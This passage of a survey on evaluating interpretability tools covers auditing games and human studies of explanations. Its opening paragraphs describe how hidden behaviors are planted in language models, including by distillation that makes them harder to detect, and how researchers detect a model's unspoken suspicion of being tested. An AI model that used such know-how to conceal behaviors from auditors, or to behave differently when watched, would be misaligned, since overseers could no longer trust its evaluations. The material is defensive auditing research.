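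Two methods usually made the behavior hard to find. One inserted it during a stage of the model's original training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This imitates how a model might acquire a behavior by accident. The other trained a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had the behavior. Activation oracles identified the behavior 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in these copies. Szablewski and colleagues suggest this is because the copies learn only from ordinary-looking answers and never see the unnatural training texts. They recommend that benchmarks include several ways of planting the behavior and always match its strength across models. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of these effects in larger models is unclear.

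Planting can also damage a model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in 20.3% of their transcripts, the target continued past its answer and wrote the user's reply. They traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found subtler damage in 80 of the Pando models, which kept only 86% of the original model's chat quality score. When they retrained these models with a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most where general abilities recovered most. In 19 models from the Szablewski study, the success of the logit lens had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test.

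Training traces can therefore make a tool look better than it is, while damage can make it look worse, so nobody can correct for planting by subtracting a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues suggest checking each model's general abilities and the naturalness of its outputs as well as the planted behavior. They also propose averaging its weights with those of the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*<sub>original</sub> + *q* *W*<sub>planted</sub>

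The model has the full behavior and all the damage at *q* = 1, and neither at *q* = 0. A researcher can look for a value in between that keeps the behavior and removes most of the damage.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) study odd behavior that they did not plant in the model. Their method, CHIVE, looks for such behavior in the model's answers to prompts taken mostly from real chatbot conversations. An AI agent then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

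In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function with two parameters, "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range, for example as 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the parameter names caused the error, so it renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. The error then occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

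The explanation that Gemma relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic is useful because it predicts what an edit will do. It is a claim about the model's behavior, not its internal computation. Karvonen and colleagues treat the agent's explanations as possibly wrong and score tools only by the measured effects.

They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and discarded the cases in between. The wide gap is sensible because, with 30 responses to each version, the standard error of the difference can be as large as √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 13 points.

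A predictor agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It either had no tool or could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues chose these because all three had helped in auditing games. These are the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

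| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved Gemini's performance, and two clearly worsened it. The result was the same for a second target model, for other numbers of tool calls, and after another AI model had spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

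### Why the tools stopped helping

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools succeed in auditing games because a planted behavior looks out of place. If a model has a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. But the cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt already. For example, the investigator can see the names "max" and "min" but needs to find out whether they affect the behavior.

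The tools rarely supplied that information. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation. The logit lens had a similar problem in Pando, where it responded to the facts in the input whether or not the model used them.

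Individual cases show that an autoencoder's descriptions can both help and mislead a predictor. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to estimate whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from models that can't, so the predictor correctly lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25. In another case, Gemma had to look up the goals of streamers on the video site Twitch, and it chose a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. Because the descriptions referred to famous streamers, the predictor decided that the default didn't matter and lowered its probability from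 0.56, which was correct, to 0.32, which was incorrect.

The experiment covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict. They suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case tools would need to use the model's weights or circuits. Or activations may contain the information, but current tools don't extract it. The experiment also left out gradient-based attribution, the one approach that helped in Pando. Some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score.

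### Using checkable cases as a proxy

A high score on this test would have no direct use, because anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues defend it as a proxy evaluation. People most need interpretability tools when they have no other way to check the answer, for instance when they want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test and didn't say so. No one can score a tool on such cases directly, but researchers can score it on similar questions about why a model did something unusual, where they can measure the answer. A tool's performance on these questions is some evidence of whether to trust it in the cases nobody can check.

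Some researchers would reply that the tools are for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their autoencoders for this purpose and used them in checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not.

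Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such discoveries required a tool. They described the behavior in four of these cases to two older Claude models, left out the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60% of attempts. They conclude that a capable model can usually guess the explanation, and that the harder problem is choosing the right guess. But four published cases are a small sample, and the comparison doesn't apply to auditing games, where the investigator has no odd behavior to start from.

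Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy argument also depends on how much the causes that prompt edits can reveal overlap with the causes people want the tools to find. The overlap seems weakest when people want to know whether a model has a certain thought at all. Finding an unspoken suspicion of being tested is more like finding a secret word than like predicting the effect of an edit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders detected this suspicion more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. But whether the suspicion changed the model's behavior is a causal question, and the same type of tool gave no uplift on causal questions.

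## Testing explanations with people

In most of those tests, the investigators were AI agents. When loan officers or doctors will use an explanation, researchers have to test it on people, and the result can depend on how they design the study.

### Designing a study

If a bank wants to know whether SHAP scores help its loan officers make better decisions, the participants should be loan officers, since members of the public may read the scores differently. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies with users, of which 33 tested non-experts, 29 tested domain experts and 17 tested both. Only one of the 79 studies included people who reported a visual impairment, although most explanations were visual.

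Replacing human participants with a language model can give misleading results. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people tried to tell whether an AI had written a text, and their baseline accuracy was close to chance. A language model in their place was right 76.4% of the time, perhaps because it could already recognize AI-written text.

The bank needs at least three groups. One sees only the application, another also sees the model's prediction, and a third sees both plus an explanation. The uplift from the explanation is the difference in performance between the last two groups. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticizes a study that left out the middle group. In that study, five anesthesiologists judged the risk of low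 blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than on their own, but the model's predictions may have produced the whole improvement.

The bank should measure success at the task, such as the share of correct decisions, and should choose the measure before collecting any data. It can also ask the officers whether they trust or like the explanations, but it should report those answers separately, because such answers often don't match performance.

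The number of participants depends on how small an effect the bank wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

*n* ≈ 16/*d*²

people. That is 64 per group for half a standard deviation and 1,600 for a tenth. A bank with only a few loan officers can instead have each of them work under every condition and assign the applications to conditions at random. The result may then not apply to other officers.

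### Predicting the model's output

Many studies use a simplified task called simulation. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and perhaps an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited input.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) ran both tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted whether a model would classify a sentence from a film review as positive, or a person as earning more than $50,000 a year.

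In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The explained examples had to differ from the test inputs because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, which would give away the answer. In the counterfactual test, the students predicted the effect of each edit first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the original inputs, so students could not succeed just by giving the true answer.

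Only two improvements were statistically significant:

| Explanation | Where it helped | Accuracy before | Improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Income data, both tests combined | About 71% | 11.3 points (± 8.8) |
| Prototypes, which compare the input with a typical example | Counterfactual test, both types of data combined | About 63% | 9.5 points (± 8.6) |

Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, so chance alone could easily have produced one of these results. The intervals are also so wide that the study could have missed useful improvements from the other methods.

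In the counterfactual test, the model classified one sentence, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. LIME showed that "funny" and "moment" outweighed "sucks". The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so a student could work out that the output would stay the same. Five of six answers were correct with LIME or prototypes, compared with three of six before the explanations. In another case, the Anchor method gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive output, but the edit removed that word, so the explanation no longer applied.

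The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. A combination of all the methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The ratings therefore did not reliably indicate which explanations helped.

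### Transparent models and missed mistakes

People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this with an inherently interpretable model in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 online participants.

Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Each saw a model with either two or eight features, and saw either its coefficients and prediction or only its prediction. The models gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behavior had to come from the presentation. A pilot study had shown how many people the first experiment needed for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely their estimates followed the model's.

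People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its output much better, by about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment. They also reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box did. But they did not follow those predictions any more closely, although copying them would have made their own predictions more accurate.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers used a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high.

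| Experiment | Participants | How seeing the coefficients affected correction of this price |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 1,250 | Less correction, by 0.19 standard deviations |
| 2: Typical US prices | 750 | Less correction, by 0.34 |
| 3: People made their own estimates first | 1,000 | Almost no difference |
| 4: No warning | 397 | Less correction, by 0.37 |
| 4: A message pointed out the unusual layout | 403 | Almost no difference |

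The effect sizes are calculated from the paper's test statistics. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout. The last experiment supports this, because the harm disappeared when a message drew attention to the layout. The third experiment is harder to interpret because people made their own estimates first. This may have led them to study each apartment more carefully, but it also gave them a different number to start from.

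### Explanations of wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people recognize an image classifier's mistakes. Its 19 studies each had 50 online participants. In one task, people saw a photo of a bird and an explanation of the model's prediction, without species names, and judged whether the prediction was correct.

| Method | What the explanation shows | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions |
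|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | A heat map of important regions | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | A heat map of the evidence from small regions | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Parts of the photo matched with parts of training photos | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Similar matches, arranged as a decision tree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. In a harder task, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and chose the prediction they thought was correct. With GradCAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing.

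Kim and colleagues attribute their results to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a claim one has already seen. But none of their groups judged predictions without explanations, because with the species names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging. The results therefore show that the explanations rarely helped people spot mistakes, but they don't show that the explanations made people more trusting. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that HIVE hid the activation values that prototype models use to classify an image, so participants did not see the whole decision process.

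People still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one.

### Fraud analysts and a changed verdict

The participants in these experiments were not experts doing their own jobs. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) came closer to this by testing three professional analysts who reviewed an online retailer's payments for fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that the analysts were much less accurate with the model's risk score than with the transaction data alone, and that explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy.

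Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the same three explanation methods, but made it more like the analysts' real work:

| | Earlier study | New study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent payments | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
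| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant ones |

Accuracy treats all errors alike, but the retailer loses more from some than from others. The new measure, percent dollar regret, compares the revenue lost with the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. With the values the researchers chose, it is

regret = (0.8*B* + 3*F*) / 4*L*

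where *B* is the value of legitimate orders that analysts blocked, *F* is the value of fraudulent orders they approved, and *L* is the value of all legitimate orders. The 4 includes a customer's expected future purchases. Take 100 orders of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent. An analyst who wrongly blocks ten has a regret of 2.4%, while one who misses ten frauds has a regret of 8.8%, although both are 90% accurate.

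| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
| The same, with TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
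| The same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate. None of the three explanations significantly changed their regret or accuracy compared with the score alone, and two made them significantly slower. Real explanations did no better than random features. The analysts felt sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone, but they did not escalate significantly fewer payments.

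The studies differed in too many ways to tell which difference changed the conclusion. The new study had only three analysts, so it could also have missed a modest benefit. The analysts saw the explanation methods in a fixed order, with the placebos last, and may have learned to ignore explanations before they reached the placebos.

### Why a person and a model can do worse than the model

Overreliance means following a model when it is wrong. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Suppose a model chooses between approval and refusal and is right with probability *p*. If a person rejects a share *u* of its correct advice and overrules a share *c* of its wrong advice, their joint accuracy is

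*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Suppose a model is right about 80% of loan applications, and a loan officer rejects 15% of its correct advice and overrules 40% of its mistakes. Together they are right 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 76% of the time, which is worse than the model alone. The officer sees four times as much correct advice as wrong advice, so to beat the model, the share of mistakes the officer overrules would have to be more than four times the share of correct advice the officer rejects. This gets harder as the model becomes more accurate.

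Now suppose explanations only make the officer more trusting, so that *u* falls to 10% and *c* to 35%. Joint accuracy rises to 79%, even though the officer catches fewer mistakes. Higher average accuracy can therefore hide overreliance, so researchers should report results for correct and wrong advice separately.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This small overall gain did not come from participants getting better at catching mistakes. They overruled 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

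A high trust rating is not a sign of success on its own. In an experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that those who trusted the system more were better at adopting its correct advice but worse at keeping to their own judgment when its advice was wrong.

Making explanations more convincing may not help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people given neutral explanations and lower among those given explanations designed to persuade.

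### The average benefit

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks in a meta-analysis:

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions with explanations, compared with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Predictions with explanations, compared with predictions alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

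Most of the benefit therefore comes from the predictions. With an effect of 0.09, the average person who sees explanations does better than about 54% of people who see only predictions. By the earlier formula, a study would need almost 2,000 people per group to detect an effect this small.

Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. The analysis excluded simulation tests and experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, so it would not cover the experiments with Hase and Bansal's students or the fraud analysts.

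Feedback may matter more than the type of explanation. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analyzed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people with AI help did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When participants saw explanations but never learned the right answers, they performed 0.31 standard deviations below that benchmark. When they learned the right answer after each case, they performed 0.30 above it, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

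This makes sense, because people can't learn when to distrust a model if they never find out when it was wrong. But only ten of the studies gave such feedback, and none compared the same task with and without it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

### Where explanations helped

Explanations can be clearly useful on some tasks even when their average benefit across tasks is small. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyzed two experiments. All three types of explanation improved people's decisions when they had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Explanations barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what people could already see in the text.

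By this reasoning, people who know less about a task should gain more from explanations, and some studies support this. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that explanations could improve decisions about tutoring, particularly for novices. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that people without medical training interpreted radiology reports more accurately when the AI's suggestions came with explanations.

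Explanations can help experts too. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a controlled study that varied whether a clinical system's recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall than those who did not at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The review also warns that very reassuring explanations and time pressure can lead to overreliance.

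An explanation's form can matter for a particular task, even though it made no clear difference in Haag's averages. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments with non-experts, one on tabular data and one on text, in which showing similar past cases improved decisions but highlighting important features did not.

Researchers can also train explanations to improve decisions directly. In the experiment on AI-written text, they trained a simulator on people's decisions and used it to optimize the explanations. People who saw these explanations were right 63.8% of the time. Five other types of explanation helped people recognize human writing, but none raised their accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%.

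In debugging, people look for faults in the model instead of deciding individual cases. Evidence from people is limited. Only four human teams played the first auditing game, too few to measure how much any one tool helped.

In a small example of successful debugging, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their model's coefficients that it would overprice apartments with too many bathrooms, and they used this to design the test apartments. Participants who saw the same coefficients corrected the mistake less than those who didn't, perhaps because their task was to estimate a price rather than look for faults.

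## Whether automatic scores predict success on real tasks

An automatic score can stand in for experiments with people only if explanations with better scores also bring better results for users. To check, researchers have to measure the same explanations both ways, which few have done. (The SAEBench audit compared scores with known features, not with anyone's success at a task.)

### Deletion scores and heat maps

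Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six attribution methods with 1,150 online participants in three scenarios:

| Images | What people needed to understand | Heat maps that clearly helped |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | The classifier uses the background, such as snow | GradCAM, occlusion, SmoothGrad |
| Leaves from two plant families | How the classifier distinguishes leaves that non-experts can't | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients |
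| Kit foxes and red foxes | Why the classifier often confuses them | None |

Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and heat maps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps. They did this three times. The usefulness of a method is the average over the three rounds of

accuracy after training with heat maps / accuracy after training without them

People's accuracy on the images of huskies and wolves was 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% with GradCAM, and 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% without heat maps. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and their average, 1.34, is GradCAM's usefulness score. Another group saw heat maps that had nothing to do with the classifier and scored only 0.95, so GradCAM did more than make people look harder at the images.

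Deletion scores had a weak and possibly negative relationship with usefulness. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful in the two scenarios where heat maps helped. Choosing a method by its deletion score is therefore risky, although six methods per scenario are too few to establish that better deletion scores make heat maps less useful.

Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier uses but not which features of those parts matter. Knowing that the classifier uses the ears doesn't help someone who can't tell which ear shape it associates with red foxes. Across the three scenarios, heat maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. If this is the reason, heat maps with better deletion scores would not have helped.

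Attribution methods differ in many ways besides faithfulness, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled faithfulness directly. They gave 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and asked them to predict a model's output on artificial data, so that prior knowledge couldn't help. People did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Faithfulness therefore affected how well people predicted the model, but a method could become noticeably more faithful without improving their predictions.

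Other scores measure how well a heat map covers the object that people have marked in the image. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) had 320 lay people judge whether a classifier's labels were correct. Across images, the correlation between three such scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. The classifier had labeled all the images in this analysis correctly, so the result doesn't show whether the scores predict how well people catch the classifier's mistakes.

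### Counterfactuals and people's ratings

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic scores with people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals on whether they seemed accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

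Only one score had a clear correlation with the average of these ratings across all 85 counterfactuals. This was the trust score, which measures how much closer a counterfactual is to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation was 0.31. The other six, including the number of features changed and the size of the change, had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. (The ratings ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". Unless the researchers reversed them, a positive correlation means that people liked the higher-scoring counterfactuals less.)

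The results also depended on the topic. A counterfactual scores high on diversity if the features it changes are largely unrelated to one another. Diversity correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. A developer therefore could not assume that more diversity would please users, regardless of whether high ratings were good or bad.

Combining the scores didn't help. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven and trained several types of model to predict the ratings from them. They measured success on new counterfactuals with

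*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average rating)

Random forests did best, but their average *R*² was −0.47, which is worse than always guessing the average. One combination reached an *R*² of 0.33 for one of the ratings, but the best of 127 attempts will look good partly by luck.

The study had 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, so it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, and models with up to seven inputs easily overfit so little data. The results are good evidence against a strong link between these scores and people's ratings, but they don't rule out a modest one.

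Ratings are also a proxy, because nobody in the study had to use the counterfactuals for a task. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of quality. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people judged whether medical images were correctly aligned. Those who saw explanations of the AI's advice gave higher ratings for trust and helpfulness, but their accuracy was 68%, compared with 71% for advice alone. So a score could predict ratings perfectly and still favor explanations that don't improve decisions.

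Ratings from professionals don't necessarily match automatic scores either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that standard scores for SHAP-style explanations had no positive association with how clear analysts found the explanations or how confident they felt. Analysts were less confident with explanations that used fewer features, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to understand.

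One automatic measure, the distance between an original loan application and a changed version, did better. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* describes a study by Tominaga and colleagues in which participants in Japan imagined that a lender had refused them a loan and rated possible changes to their application. The distance correlated moderately with how willing they said they were to make the change. This supports using distance to choose advice for applicants, although participants only had to say whether they would make a change, such as paying off a debt, which is easier than making it.

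### Predicting the AI and making the decision

The participants in Colin's and Baer's experiments predicted a model's output. How well people do this may be a poor guide to how well they use explanations to make their own decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks. Participants saw photos of meals and a simulated AI's judgment of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The judgments were right 75% of the time. The explanations were either four photos of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had supposedly recognized.

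In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgment. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with both types of explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's judgment** | | |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meals themselves** | | |
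| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

A researcher who ran only the prediction task would have found no difference in accuracy and missed a 15-point difference in how well people handled the AI's mistakes. Which explanations people trusted and preferred also reversed between the tasks. When people made their own judgments, they preferred the ingredient lists, which were less helpful for spotting mistakes.

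Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's output forces people to study the explanation, whereas people judging a meal can ignore it. The results of a small follow-up are consistent with this. When 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task.

Even a test with real decisions needs an AI with a realistic error rate, because that rate can affect which explanation works better. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations. But if the percentages in the table are exact, the similar meals are better for an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time, while the ingredient lists would be better for one that is wrong less than a sixth of the time.

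### Simulated users

Some tests without human participants have correctly predicted which explanations would help people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replaced the participants with a small machine learning model. They trained it on examples that paired the information a person would see, such as an input with its SHAP scores, with the correct answer. The model's accuracy on new examples shows whether the explanation contains the information needed for the task.

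They compared these simulated users with people on three tasks. On predicting a model's output, LIME came out ahead of Anchors, as it had with Hase and Bansal's students. For the other two tasks, they ran their own experiments with 20 online participants per explanation:

| Task | Explanation | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the output would rise if a feature increased | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
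| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | Generalized additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect that average ages had replaced missing ones in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | Generalized additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In both tasks, the explanations that far outperformed the others in simulation also did so in tests with people. LIME was the best explanation for one task but helped little with the other, so a single general score could not have ranked the methods correctly for both.

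Small differences in the simulated users' scores meant little, and people were much less accurate than the simulated users. Simulated users are better for ruling out explanations than for proving them useful. A high score shows that the answer is in the explanation, but not that people will find it. If a model can't extract the answer after 1,000 training examples, though, people who have seen 15 probably can't either, unless they know something about the subject that the model doesn't.

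*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied the simulation to the three explanation methods that the fraud analysts had used. Like the experiment with the analysts, the simulation showed no significant difference between the three. This is only weak support, because both tests may have been too insensitive to detect a difference.

### Language models as participants

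Language models can also replace human participants without being trained for the task. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* extended this approach to 14 models and five published studies. For four of the studies, it reported the rank correlation between the models' ordering of the explanations and people's, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The averages over the 14 models ranged from 0.57 to 0.76.

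These averages are encouraging, but three of the four studies compared only three conditions. Three of the six possible orders have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order, so a model that ordered the conditions at random would score 0.5 or higher half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly in two of these studies, but had a correlation of −0.5 in the third, where healthcare professionals had used explanations to improve a model's training data. Nearly all the models had positive correlations, which is stronger evidence than any single model's score, although models with similar training may make similar mistakes.

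A language model's answers can be far from people's and still give the right order. If people's average result is μ<sub>1</sub> with one explanation and μ<sub>2</sub> with another, and the model's errors are ε<sub>1</sub> and ε<sub>2</sub>, the order is safe whenever

|ε<sub>1</sub> − ε<sub>2</sub>| < |μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>|

In a study of how well people learned to estimate blood alcohol levels, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals and 59.0% without explanations. A language model that overestimated these figures by 20 and 22 points would still rank the two conditions correctly, at 83.6% and 81.0%. With errors of 20 and 26 points, its estimates would be 83.6% and 85.0%, and the explanations would seem harmful. Language models are therefore most reliable when the differences between explanations are large, and in those cases a small experiment with people would also be enough.

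Language models can also be too good at the task. In one test on text, they were so accurate without explanations that adding them could make little difference. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* recommends using language models to complement user studies, for example to choose which methods to try with people. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to test concept-based explanations, also presents them as an approximation rather than a replacement.

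### Validating a score for one task

Moshkovitz and colleagues call their proposal to validate scores with people task-grounded objective evaluation. A researcher could do it in four steps:

1. Choose the task, the users and the measure of success.
2. Score several explanation methods automatically, and measure how well users do the task with each.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of results.
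4. Check whether it holds for other users, data and methods.

The second step has to measure what users achieve, not just whether the explanations contain useful evidence. In AuditBench, tools often produced good evidence that didn't help the investigator succeed.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether deletion scores predict which explanations help its compliance officers find discriminatory refusals. It tests five methods (the results are invented):

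| Method | Rank by deletion score | Rank by discriminatory refusals found | Difference *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
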